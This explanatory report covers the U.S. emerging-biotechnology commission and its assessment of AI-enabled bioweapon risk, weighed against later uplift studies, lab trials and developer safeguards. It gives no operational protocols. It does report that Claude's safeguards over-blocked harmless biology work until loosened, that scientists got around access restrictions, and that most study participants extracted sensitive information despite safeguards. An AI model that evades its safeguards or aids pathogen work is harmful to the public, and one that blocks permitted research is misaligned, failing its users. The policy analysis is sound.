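# The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology and Its Treatment of Artificial Intelligence

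## What the commission is and what Congress asked of it

The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is a temporary advisory body in the U.S. legislative branch. Congress created it in December 2021 to study how advances in biotechnology affect national defense. The commission published its final report, *Charting the Future of Biotechnology*, on April 8, 2025. It concluded that China is quickly moving toward dominance in biotechnology and that the United States has about three years to act, after which it may fall behind permanently. The commission made 49 recommendations to Congress and called for investing at least $15 billion over five years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025), a briefing for members of Congress.

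Artificial intelligence is central to that case. The commissioners hold that biotechnology combined with AI will change defense, food and medicine, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026). The combination also carries risks, because a model that can design a useful protein may help someone design a harmful one. The commission published papers on AI and biology in 2024, before finalizing its recommendations. By August 1, 2026, Congress had written 25 of those recommendations into law, in full or in part, according to NSCEB (2026). How the commissioners weighed the dangers of AI in biology against its potential benefits therefore affects federal policy as well as their own report.

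### Basic terms

Congress did not define "emerging biotechnology" when it set up the commission. The Congressional Research Service uses the term for several scientific disciplines and techniques that let people engineer biology for medicine, agriculture and manufacturing, and gives the gene-editing tool CRISPR as its example. The commission's own scope is similar, covering the design and engineering of biological systems, devices and parts. Biomanufacturing, which Congress mentions alongside biotechnology throughout the statute, means using living cells to make products, as brewers use yeast to make alcohol.

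Two kinds of AI model come up often in this field. A large language model (LLM) learns mainly from text and underlies chatbots and software agents. A biological design tool (BDT) learns from biological data and predicts or designs sequences, proteins or other biological parts. A researcher who wants a protein that sticks to a particular target could ask an LLM how people usually find one, or use a BDT to generate candidate sequences. The commission uses "AIxBio", or AI-enabled biology, to mean the use of AI models to predict, design or run experiments on biological systems.

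Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to harmful biological material or accidental release of it. Biosecurity means preventing theft, misuse or deliberate release, and it covers knowledge and tools as well as the material. Biodefense means preparing for, detecting and responding to biological attacks and outbreaks, whatever their origin. A sealed cabinet that keeps a virus away from a technician is a biosafety measure, a lock on the freezer is a biosecurity measure, and a vaccine stockpile is a biodefense measure.

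Gene synthesis is the making of DNA to order. A customer sends a company a sequence as a computer file and gets back the physical molecule, without needing a sample of the source organism. In gene synthesis screening, the company checks the order and the customer for signs of danger. Screening matters for AI because a design tool outputs only a string of letters, which somebody must then turn into a molecule.

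### How Congress came to create it

In September 2021, the House put a version of the commission into its bill for that year's National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual US defense policy law. The House called it the National Security Commission on Synthetic Biology, after the branch of biotechnology in which engineers write or rewrite an organism's DNA. Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican on the House Armed Services Committee, said in a statement carried by WisPolitics that the commission would "get ahead of the biological threats of the future." The pandemic was plainly part of the case for the commission, since Gallagher used the same sentence to welcome a requirement for the Defense Department to report to Congress on the World Military Games in Wuhan, as a step toward understanding the origins of COVID-19.

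Gallagher and Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, are the most likely House sponsors of the commission. Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company that engineers cells for industrial customers, thanked both of them for establishing it, along with the four leaders of the Armed Services Committees: Senators Jack Reed and James Inhofe and Representatives Adam Smith and Mike Rogers. Ginkgo had an interest in the result, so its account may not be fully reliable, though Gallagher's own statement supports what it said about his role. The company expected a strategy for defending the country against biological threats and a strategy for making the United States the leader of the global bioeconomy. On the second point, it cited a forecast of up to $4 trillion a year in direct economic impact from industrial biology, much of it from applications like those that Ginkgo's customers build.

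The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022* (2021) became law on December 27, 2021. By then the House and Senate had settled on the broader term "emerging biotechnology" in place of "synthetic biology".

Congress had a model in the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a temporary panel chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, which had published its final report earlier in 2021. CNAS's *FY2022 National Defense Authorization Act* (2021) collects comments on the act by staff of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. In it, Martijn Rasser wrote that the biotechnology commission's duties mirrored those of the AI commission, many of whose recommendations had already become law. He considered the new commission the most consequential technology provision in the act. Another contributor, Megan Lamberth, noted that the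 act also enacted several more of the AI commission's proposals, on subjects such as talent, research spending and how institutions work.

That record explains the appeal of the format. Congress passes a defense authorization act every year, so a commission that drafts proposals to fit one has a bill they could be added to. The Armed Services Committees, which appoint most of the commissioners, also write that bill. In 2024, well before their final report, the biotechnology commissioners released a series of policy options and urged lawmakers to include them in the act for fiscal year 2025, according to a July update (NSCEB 2024).

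### What the statute requires

Congress established the commission in section 1091 of the act, *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology*. The commission's stated purpose is to examine emerging biotechnology, and make recommendations about it, as it pertains to the "current and future missions and activities of the Department of Defense." The next subsection is broader. It directs the commission to consider the methods, means and investments the United States needs to "advance and secure" the development of biotechnology and comprehensively meet national security and defense needs. Farm policy and drug approvals could fit within this broader mandate, but hardly within the stated purpose.

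The commission has little formal power. The Secretary of Defense and other agency heads must give it full and timely cooperation, and it may request information from any federal department, but Congress did not give it the power to compel companies or universities to hand over anything. It submits an unclassified report to the President and the congressional defense committees, and may add a classified annex.

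Congress then listed twelve matters for the review, lettered (A) to (L). The table summarizes them and groups them by main concern.

| Factor | What the commission had to consider | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| A | US global competitiveness in biotechnology and biomanufacturing, including investment and partnerships with industry | Competitiveness |
| B | How to maintain and protect a technological advantage | Competitiveness |
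| C | Trends in international cooperation and competitiveness, including foreign investment | Competitiveness |
| D | More emphasis on, and money for, basic and advanced research | Competitiveness |
| E | Advanced development and testing, growth of the bioeconomy, and military adoption | Competitiveness |
| F | Workforce and education, including data science and bioinformatics | Competitiveness |
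| G | Risks and threats that come with advances in the military use of biotechnology | Risk |
| H | Ethical, legal, social and environmental considerations | Ethics |
| I | International standards for the tools of biotechnology, biomanufacturing, related cybersecurity and digital biosecurity | Standards |
| J | Data sharing among government, industry and universities, with protection for privacy and security | Both |
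| K | The transformative potential of a fast-changing field, and mechanisms for managing it | Both |
| L | Anything else that the commission considers relevant to national security | Open |

Half of the factors concern competitiveness and a quarter concern risk, ethics or standards. These counts are a crude measure of emphasis, because Congress did not weight the factors and the commissioners were free to spend most of their report on factor (G). The wording is better evidence. Factor (G) ties "risks and threats" to the military employment of biotechnology, which on a plain reading excludes laboratory accidents and attacks by private groups. The words "biosafety", "pandemic" and "pathogen" do not appear in section 1091, and "biosecurity" appears only once, in the phrase "digital biosecurity". This is surprisingly little coverage of biological risk for a law that Congress passed in the second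 year of COVID-19 and that Gallagher had promoted as an answer to biological threats.

Congress allowed the commission to examine catastrophic biological risk but did not require it to. Such risk means the risk of an event, above all an engineered pandemic, that causes mass death across many countries. The phrase "advance and secure" is broad enough to cover the subject, and factor (L) is broader still.

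The statute also does not mention China. Congress wrote of "global competitiveness" and "foreign investments" but named no rival, so the commissioners chose to build their report around one. They also later described their mandate in stronger terms than Congress had used. *About the Commissioners*, a page of NSCEB's final report, describes their task as making practical recommendations "to preserve American dominance in this field." The closest language in the statute is factor (B), one of twelve, which covers maintaining and protecting a technological advantage.

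### Where artificial intelligence enters

Section 1091 does not contain the terms "artificial intelligence" or "machine learning", which is odd for a law modeled on a commission on AI. This is partly because Congress passed the act in 2021, almost a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few legislators had reason to think of a chatbot as a source of laboratory advice.

Congress's instructions cover AI through more general language. The main phrase is "associated technologies", which Congress used in its basic instruction to the commission and in five of the twelve factors, but never defined. Read naturally, it covers any technology that biotechnologists depend on, which by 2023 clearly included AI. Factor (F) includes data science and bioinformatics (the analysis of biological data by computer) among the skills that the country needs. In factor (J), Congress asked for ways to share data,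 which is what developers of design tools most need. Factor (I) includes "digital biosecurity", also undefined, which people in the field generally use to mean protecting biological data and the computers and networked machines that handle it.

In most of these places, Congress treated computing as a way to speed up research, and in factor (I) as something for the government to protect. It did not ask what an AI model might enable a person to do, so the commission did not have to say whether LLMs make a biological attack easier for a novice or whether BDTs could help an expert make a pathogen more dangerous. The commission could still answer these questions if its members thought them important.

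### Who served

Section 1091 provides for twelve commissioners. The chairs and ranking minority members of the House and Senate Armed Services Committees each choose two, one from Congress and one from outside it. The Speaker of the House, the House minority leader, and the Senate majority and minority leaders each choose one. The two committee chairs jointly pick the commission's chair, and the two ranking members pick its vice chair. All commissioners from outside Congress must be recognized experts from private life with experience in biotechnology, in its use by policymakers and military leaders, or in national security policy.

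The Senate Armed Services Committee's *Armed Services Committees Leadership Announces Chair and Vice Chair Selections* lists the full roster. Jason Kelly, co-founder and chief executive of Ginkgo Bioworks, became chair, and Michelle Rozo, a molecular biologist, became vice chair. Rozo had been director of technology and national security at the National Security Council and had coordinated the development of a national biotechnology and biomanufacturing initiative at the White House. The four legislators on the commission were Senators Todd Young (R-Indiana) and Alex Padilla (D-California) and Representatives Stephanie Bice (R-Oklahoma) and Ro Khanna (D-California).

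Inside Defense reported the backgrounds of the other members. Schmidt came from Google and had been the first chairman of the Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology. Alexander Titus worked at Google Research and had earlier been the Pentagon's assistant director for biotechnology. Angela Belcher headed MIT's biological engineering department. Dawn Meyerriecks had been the CIA's deputy director for science and technology, and Dov Zakheim had been the Defense Department's chief financial officer. Paul Arcangeli had worked on the staff of the House Armed Services Committee for 18 years.

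The commission had two members from Google, one of whom had already run a national commission on AI, and a good deal of experience in defense and intelligence. No member's announced background was in public health or pandemic preparedness. Those biographies leave out a lot, and Rozo and Titus had probably dealt with biological threats when they handled biotechnology policy at the Pentagon. Still, the members' backgrounds have a similar emphasis to the statute.

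The act established the commission on January 26, 2022, and allowed 45 days for appointments. Anyone who missed that deadline would lose the power to appoint, and the commission would shrink by the number of unfilled seats. The Armed Services leaders announced their eight choices in March 2022, but the other four, Rozo, Schmidt, Belcher and Meyerriecks, did not become public until the end of December. In October 2024 Khanna introduced the *BioTech Innovation and National Security Continuation Act* (2024), a one-page bill that would have made three changes to section 1091, one of which was to treat late appointments as valid.

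### Conflicts of interest

The House version of September 2021 barred people with a financial interest from membership. The enacted law is less strict. Congress told the commission to avoid conflicts of interest and the appearance of them, but put the instruction in a paragraph about gifts of goods and services. The same paragraph subjects members to the ethics rules of the House and Senate. The qualifications clause invites the appointment of biotechnology experts from private life, many of whom will own shares in biotechnology firms or work for them.

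Kelly is the obvious case, because he led a commission advising Congress on synthetic biology while running Ginkgo, a company that stood to gain from more federal support for it. In April 2021, eight months before the act passed, he testified to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, another advisory body of Congress, about the strategic importance of synthetic biology to the economy and to international competition (Kelly 2021, *Testimony of Jason Kelly*). Ginkgo was then worth more than $4 billion. In March 2024, while leading the biotechnology commission, he appeared before the House select committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, which Gallagher chaired. He specified at the start of his written testimony that he was speaking for Ginkgo and not for the commission (Kelly 2024, *Written Testimony of Jason Kelly*).

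Rozo, too, had a second post. *Biotech 101* (Schneider and Ottinger, 2024), an interview with the chair and vice chair, introduced Rozo as a vice president of In-Q-Tel, a firm that invests in technology companies on behalf of US intelligence agencies.

Nothing here suggests that a private interest decided a particular recommendation, and Kelly left almost seven months before the final report. The commission announced the change on September 12, 2024 in *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Selects Senator Todd Young as Chair* (2024), where Kelly cited a return to full-time attention on Ginkgo. A narrow range of opinion is a more plausible worry, because a commission that draws its experts from companies, investors and agencies with a stake in American biotechnology is unlikely to spend long asking whether the field should grow more slowly.

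Young, a politician with no biotechnology company to run, was already a member and took over as chair. The commission finished its work with eleven members, four from Congress and seven from outside. The NSCEB newsletter of September 2026 quotes Young telling *The Washingtonian* that the job of government is "to deal with tail risks", meaning improbable but disastrous events.

### Timetable and end date

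Congress set a schedule that the commission could not have kept. The interim report was due in late January 2023, one year after the commission was established but less than a month after the public learned the names of all its members. The commission delivered it in December 2023. The final report was originally due in January 2024. By the time of Khanna's bill that October, Congress had already extended the commission's deadline from two years to three, and Khanna proposed another six months, which would move it to July 2025.

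The commission conducted its research from April 2023 to February 2025 and published its final report that April. According to the National Law Review, the research included more than 1,800 consultations, a review of classified and unclassified material, site visits around the United States, and meetings with foreign governments and technology leaders. The report would have missed the three-year deadline but was delivered well within Khanna's.

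The original section 1091 ends the commission 18 months after it submits the final report. Counting from April 8, 2025, that is October 8, 2026. Khanna's bill would have replaced the formula with a fixed date, December 31, 2026, which is the date that now applies. In September 2026, NSCEB said its statutory authority expires on that date, and the final report also gives December 2026 as the month the commission dissolves. As of early December 2026, the commission therefore still exists.

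The commission has used the extra time mostly to promote its recommendations, though it has also published new work. In November 2025 it issued a discussion paper on American innovation, which *NSCEB Publishes Paper on Accelerating American Innovation* (Bergeson and Hutton, 2025) describes as the first in a series of new analyses. In September 2026 it published a paper on brain-computer interfaces, which lists training AI models on brain data as one of their uses. The commission also endorses bills, and by August 2026 it had taken a roadshow to 27 states. By the end of December it will have spent nearly 21 months on this work, almost as long as it took to research the report.

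## How the commission judged the risks of AI in biology

In four short papers in January 2024, the commission's staff considered whether an AI model might help somebody make a biological weapon, a question Congress had not asked. They judged that the LLMs of the day added little to the danger, and that design tools were a concern only when experts used them. Researchers have since run many of the experiments that the staff lacked. The staff's reassuring view of LLMs now looks wrong on knowledge and planning. It has held up better on laboratory work, though the best trial used models from mid-2025.

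### The papers of January 2024

Staff wrote the papers with input from the commissioners. Each of the first three papers includes a notice that its contents "do not necessarily represent positions officially adopted by the Commission." The papers are therefore good evidence of what the staff thought, but weaker evidence of what the commissioners believed.

NSCEB's *White Paper 1* (2024) explains the difference between LLMs and BDTs and lists three risks. The first is that the United States might fail to use AI in biotechnology, which would delay discoveries and could cede ground to strategic competitors. The second is that inaccurate models might waste researchers' time. The third is that someone might make or use a harmful biological agent with AI's help, though the staff acknowledged that "very little quantitative study" existed of anyone's ability to do so. The staff plainly counted slow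 adoption as a security risk in itself, although the order of the list may not be a ranking. At a workshop the commission sponsored, participants considered both the potential for misuse and the implications of not investing, according to the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Automated Laboratories for Biotechnology* (2024).

NSCEB's *White Paper 2* (2024) gives eleven examples of beneficial uses of AI in biology. The company Protera used AI to find proteins that lengthen the shelf life of bread. Salesforce built ProGen, a model that generates proteins unknown in nature. Researchers at Harvard and Oxford developed a tool to predict future variants of viruses such as the one that causes COVID-19. Such predictions help vaccine makers and might also interest an attacker, but the staff left misuse to their next paper and oversight to the fourth.

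### A table of tools and users

*White Paper 3* (2024), by NSCEB's staff, advises policymakers to assess risk by three factors: the type of tool, the user's skill at biological experiments, and whether the user means well or ill. It combines the first two in a table, restated below, that the staff adapted from an explainer by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

| User and tool | What the user gains | Risk the staff saw in January 2024 |
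|---|---|---|
| Amateur with an LLM | A quick summary of published knowledge, including knowledge about pathogens | False confidence: a novice may believe that the summary is all a weapon requires |
| Expert with an LLM | Faster reading, tips on failed experiments, new ideas | None of concern |
| Amateur with a BDT | Little, because the tools demand deep knowledge of biology and computing | None of concern |
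| Expert with a BDT | Fewer and better-aimed experiments | More harmful pathogens, designs that escape screening or detection, and a small chance of accidental harm from flawed training data |

The reasoning is that making a biological weapon takes knowledge, a design and hands-on skill. An LLM offers knowledge that an expert already has and an amateur could find online. A BDT offers a design, but this helps only someone who can operate the software and build what it proposes. Of the combinations in the table, only an expert using a BDT therefore poses a serious danger.

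The table leaves out intent, which the staff considered important but hard to determine. They discussed it mainly to point out that a well-meaning user could accidentally create something harmful if a model supplied false information. The omission matters more than they allowed. Among the "advantages" of LLMs for experts, they listed help brainstorming ways to develop or disperse new pathogens, and directly below it they entered no current risk. They presumably meant advantages to the user, but that help is dangerous if the user is malicious.

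### What the judgment rested on

In NSCEB's third paper, the staff's central claim was that "at this time" LLMs did not significantly raise the risk of a bioweapon, because they offered no new information, and no guidance on laboratory work beyond what was already on the internet. An LLM might quickly find a published mutation that makes a virus spread faster, but putting that mutation into a virus would still take extensive hands-on training, which the staff thought no LLM could provide.

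The staff cited two sources for this: an article in *Foreign Policy* and a RAND Corporation exercise that compared attack plans made with and without LLMs and found little difference. Much of the rest came from think-tank reports. When the staff suggested that the government or industry find systematic ways to assess the risk from AI models, they cited a statement by Alexander Titus, one of the commissioners.

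The commission acknowledged that the evidence for these risks was thin. Most of it came from proofs of concept, and few empirical studies had quantified the risk from any particular model. Researchers had used biological design tools to generate worrying genetic sequences on a computer, but had not shown that the sequences would work as harmful agents once synthesized.

Two months earlier, Kuiken (2023) had been less reassured in *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, a report for the Congressional Research Service. Kuiken warned that AI combined with other technologies could lower technical and knowledge barriers and so increase the number of people with certain capabilities. The report also described an experiment in which researchers retrained a drug-discovery model to seek toxicity. In under six hours, the model generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including known chemical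 warfare agents. The experiment was in chemistry, and nobody made the molecules, but it supports the staff's worry about what experts could do with design tools.

The staff knew that their verdict on LLMs might not last, and urged developers to think about guardrails before the models grew more sophisticated. The speed of change was still a problem for anyone who relied on the paper later. In June 2025 the Federation of American Scientists gathered more than 50 experts in Washington, including commission officials. Its *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) recounts that one participant pointed out that research shaping policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Participants kept the distinction between LLMs and design tools but saw danger in both, because LLMs may increase the number of people able to cause harm and design tools may extend what skilled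 people can do.

### Novices at the computer

The staff had compared LLMs with the internet, so later researchers could test their claim directly. One such test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a leading 2025 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on it, even within the experts' own specialties. The experts scored about 22% on average, though they could consult any resource except LLMs and colleagues. Claude Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released in 2026, scored 58%, according to Anthropic's *System Card* for the model. These results are hard to reconcile with the view that LLMs offer no practical guidance beyond what people can find online.

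A model's own score does not show how much it can help a beginner. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave novices problems from eight biology benchmarks, either with access to several LLMs or with only the internet. Ten participants from non-scientific backgrounds alternated between the two conditions. Another 47, with technical backgrounds and some programming experience, each worked under one condition, usually on a single long task. Participants had up to 13 hours for the hardest tasks.

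Novices with LLMs were about four times as accurate as those without (4.16, 95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Those with LLMs also outscored experts using the internet on three of the four benchmarks where such experts had been tested. The LLMs alone often did better still, which suggests that the novices were using them badly. The study was small, participants knew which condition they were in, and a few found some of the benchmark questions online. These flaws could shift the estimate but are unlikely to explain a fourfold difference.

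### Novices at the bench

The third paper's other argument concerned hands-on laboratory skill, and the evidence gives the staff more support on this point. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of the question, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together model the procedure for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received safety training but no instruction in laboratory technique. Half, chosen at random, could use only the internet, while the rest could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

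Four of the 77 people with LLMs (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, against five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within chance. People with LLMs did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but that difference narrowly missed statistical significance. They were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that LLMs multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

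The trial had too few successes to detect a modest effect on the main outcome, though it probably rules out a very large one from the models of that time. A less comforting result is that nine people with almost no laboratory experience finished the core sequence in eight weeks, five of them without an LLM.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found that tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire only by doing the work, only partly explains why the LLMs helped so little. Working with colleagues at RAND and the biosecurity group SecureBio, they read the participants' conversations with the models and checked their laboratory notebooks. In one task, Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the LLM group as having requested the right genetic material, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them used a combination and a method that could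 have worked. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded.

Bad advice from the models had therefore stopped some people before their manual skill mattered. The 41% probably overstates how well novices in general would do, since those who chose correctly may have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly written questions better, and they expect future trials to show more benefit from LLMs.

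Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), also at SecureBio, go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only foundational laboratory skills, so governments should not rely on inexperience for protection. They draw on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, which is useful evidence but not a measurement. Hong and colleagues did measure basic skills, and more than nine in ten of their novices failed to complete the core sequence. Jia and colleagues are still right that a barrier that stops most people offers weak protection if many try.

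It is also unclear how closely a trial like this resembles a real attempt. In GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, someone who worked on the trial acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the real effect. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters estimated that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the 2025 trial found a fivefold benefit from LLMs, which is far more than the original found.

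### Experts with an LLM

The staff saw no current risk in giving an expert an LLM, reasoning that experts already have the knowledge. Of all their entries, this one has held up the worst. Experts often know little about neighboring fields, and they are better able than non-experts to notice when a model is wrong.

Anthropic asked specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defense to develop catastrophic scenarios with Claude Mythos 5.1, mostly using an early version without its usual safeguards. The biologists gave its help a median score of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, meaning that it saved them meaningful time and filled gaps in neighboring fields. They judged the scenarios largely feasible, but none thought the model matched a world-leading expert. Reviewers found errors of scale, guesses presented as figures, and a tendency to return to the same design. Users who knew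 how to challenge the model caught more of these errors, while others carried them forward.

In a defensive exercise, Anthropic and a partner paired each of five biologists with an LLM specialist and gave the teams 16 hours to plan a response to an engineered crop disease. Two of the biologists were plant pathologists and three were general microbiologists. The pathologists' teams scored slightly higher, but graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Five teams are too few to prove much, but the result fits the view that an LLM can supply some of the expertise a team lacks.

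The models also have real limits. In exercises with the newer Claude Mythos 5.2, no expert team's plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, according to the system card quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Graders still estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. Models are also still poor at deciding what to try next, which is a large part of experimental skill. Outside Anthropic, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five AI agents the records from 20 real laboratory decisions and asked each to choose the next step. The best agent met about 41% of the grading criteria.

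All of this evidence concerns plans and decisions on paper. GovAI's author calls for pilot studies of expert users because the existing bench trials involve novices. This is a large gap, since experts have the best chance of turning AI advice into a working biological agent.

Intent has turned out to be as hard to judge as the staff feared. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases, published by Anthropic in September 2026, in which scientists had used its Claude chatbot for risky biology. The scientists had got around safeguards, including regional access restrictions. Yet the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026, updated in November) reports that Anthropic called them "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. The commission's staff would have placed all five cases in a cell of the table with no risk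 of concern.

### How AI developers responded

AI companies have treated the risk as possibly serious without claiming to have proved it. Zhang and colleagues note that Anthropic applied a stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4 in 2025 partly because of its own trials with novices. The company now uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a well-resourced team would need to develop a new weapon.

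Anthropic finds it hard to be sure whether Mythos 5.1 passes the lower threshold, and treats the model as though it does. It concluded that the model does not pass the higher one, but restricted access to some research capabilities anyway. OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.5 was similar. *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (Teran, 2026), a review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports that both companies placed their spring 2026 models in equivalent tiers, for models that offer meaningful help to users with some technical background but nothing close to expert help toward a novel catastrophic weapon.

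These decisions are weaker evidence than a trial, because a company may tighten its safeguards when it cannot rule out a danger, but they do change what users can get. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company offers one underlying model in two forms. Fable is open to all and has strong biology safeguards, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos. Safeguards can also hinder honest researchers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocks by about 85%, because it had been stopping too much harmless work, but kept blocking requests in dual-use fields such as virology and toxicology.

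It is less certain how well such barriers work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, which used models from 2025, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

### Design tools in expert hands

The staff put most of their concern here, and later assessments support that focus, though the staff may have overstated what the tools could do. A 2025 National Academies report, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*, which *AI-Enabled Biological Design and the Risks of Synthetic Biology* (2026) summarizes, found that existing tools could design single molecules such as proteins, and could in theory redesign toxins so that simple DNA screening would miss them. They could not reliably make an existing pathogen more virulent or transmissible, because those traits depend on many interactions between virus and host, and the data to train a model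 on them did not exist. No available tool could design a working new virus from scratch.

Within about six months, researchers at the Arc Institute had tested that last conclusion. They used Evo 2, a model trained on roughly 9 trillion base pairs of DNA, to generate complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was a much-studied virus that cannot infect humans. They built the most promising designs, and some produced new virus particles, according to *How much of a reality is AI-enabled biology?* (Igiogbe, 2026). The work partly fills a gap that the commission's staff had admitted, by showing that an AI-generated genome can function once built.

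People disagree about whether these viruses are new in a way that matters for biosecurity. In *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?*, eukaryote (2026), a blogger with academic experience of bacteriophages, argues that they are not. In eukaryote's account, the researchers trained the model heavily on close relatives of the template and then prompted it with the template's opening, which is like drilling an LLM on a famous poem, giving it the first line, and calling the result original. The argument depends on whether such a model can produce viruses very different from those it learned from. Teran reports that biological models still do badly on cases unlike their training data, especially when predicting the effects of viral mutations. This favors eukaryote's argument and leaves most of the National Academies' conclusion intact.

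### Chatbots that operate design tools

The assessment in the table's remaining cell, for an amateur with a BDT, assumed that the tools were hard to use. The staff considered what would happen if an LLM could operate them for a user. They judged this "still far from a reality", although one company had already announced a chatbot that controlled a suite of BDTs for its own employees.

About two years later, by spring 2026, general coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex could turn a plain request into a working analysis with biological software, according to Teran. In April OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a biology model that connects to more than 50 scientific tools and data sources but is available only to approved users. SecureBio tested agents on tasks such as redesigning proteins, and its *2025 in Review* reports that they could use the design tools effectively but applied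 them inconsistently. An amateur no longer needs to be able to program, but still lacks the knowledge to tell a good design from a bad one and often the developer's permission to use a model.

AI has also begun to run experiments. In a project with Kelly's company, Ginkgo Bioworks, OpenAI's GPT-5 designed and executed 36,000 experiments in an automated laboratory. Teran's interviewees cautioned that such laboratories can automate particular procedures but cannot switch between tasks as a person does. In November, *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) described AutoDNA, a system from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in which AI agents turn plain-language requests into molecular biology experiments. People built the laboratory, prepared its chemicals and fixed some of its breakdowns. AutoDNA's demonstrations used only DNA and RNA, without cells or animals, and its developers did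 not measure how much it would help a novice.

### The same novice in 2024 and 2026

The top row of the commission's January 2024 table covers an undergraduate in a technical subject who has never worked in a biology laboratory. An LLM can summarize published science for this student, and the main danger is that the student mistakes the summary for competence. The student cannot operate a biological design tool (BDT) at all.

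By late 2026, a novice with an LLM can beat experts on several written biology tests, and an agent can run design software that the student does not understand. The staff had two reasons not to worry, and neither still holds: that LLMs offer nothing beyond what is on the internet, and that BDTs are out of an amateur's reach. The student is now limited more by permission than by skill, because the public version of a leading model will refuse to help with much of virology and the student would not qualify for the unrestricted version. These limits do not apply to models that anyone can download and modify.

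Laboratory work has changed much less. The student still needs a laboratory, materials, and DNA from a supplier who may screen the order. The Congressional Research Service notes that a design may also fail. In the summer of 2025, about one in 19 novices with an LLM's help finished the core steps, and the rate was no lower among those without it. Novices using current models would probably do better, but no one knows by how much.

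The one risk that the staff associated with this student has also persisted. Anthropic's testers found that Mythos 5.1 produced optimistic plans and understated practical obstacles until someone challenged it, which a novice would rarely know to do.

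## The oversight it considered and what biosecurity organisations asked for

While its staff assessed how dangerous AI in biology might be, the commission also began to consider how the government should respond. The commissioners discussed protection against misuse in a December 2023 interim report, and in January 2024 the staff suggested several kinds of oversight for AI models. Four biosecurity organizations replied jointly that April. They supported nearly all of the commission's ideas but asked for legal requirements where the staff had offered guidance and analysis. They also objected to the staff's proposal to adjust oversight according to how the United States compares with its rivals.

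### The third pillar

NSCEB's *Interim Report* (2023) groups the commission's plans into three pillars: preparing the government for the "age of biology", accelerating innovation, and protecting against misuse while promoting norms for responsible use. It gives about ten pages to innovation and three to misuse. By then the commissioners had drafted three bills and endorsed four more, all for possible inclusion in the farm bill, and had written letters asking officials and congressional committees to fund biotechnology. None of these bills or letters dealt with misuse. The commissioners also complained that in much of the Defense Department, discussion of biotechnology "focuses overwhelmingly on bioweapons" and neglects its other uses.

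Still, the third pillar went further than Congress's instructions, which had mentioned only the risks of military biotechnology. The commissioners judged existing oversight insufficient, expected accidents as the technology spread, and counted non-state actors among the threats. They planned to study whether new technologies would make misuse easier and to look for ways existing proposals could fail. They planned to give less attention to the dangers of AI itself, because they wrote that other government bodies had already explored its promises and risks in depth. They would concentrate on helping experts adopt it responsibly. Safeguards came last of the three AI matters they listed, after adoption and data.

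The commissioners discussed DNA synthesis as both a hazard and a strategic opportunity. On misuse, they noted that no codified best practices existed for screening DNA orders or for building safeguards into synthesizers, the machines that write DNA. They planned to assess ways of codifying such practices and to identify who should carry them out. They added that some companies already screened orders without any federal incentive. They also described a newer method, enzymatic synthesis, as a possible strategic chokepoint, because the first country or company to make it work at scale might dominate the market. A government that wants its synthesis industry to grow has some reason to hesitate before adding a cost to every order, but a rule that binds every seller would also help the firms that already pay for screening.

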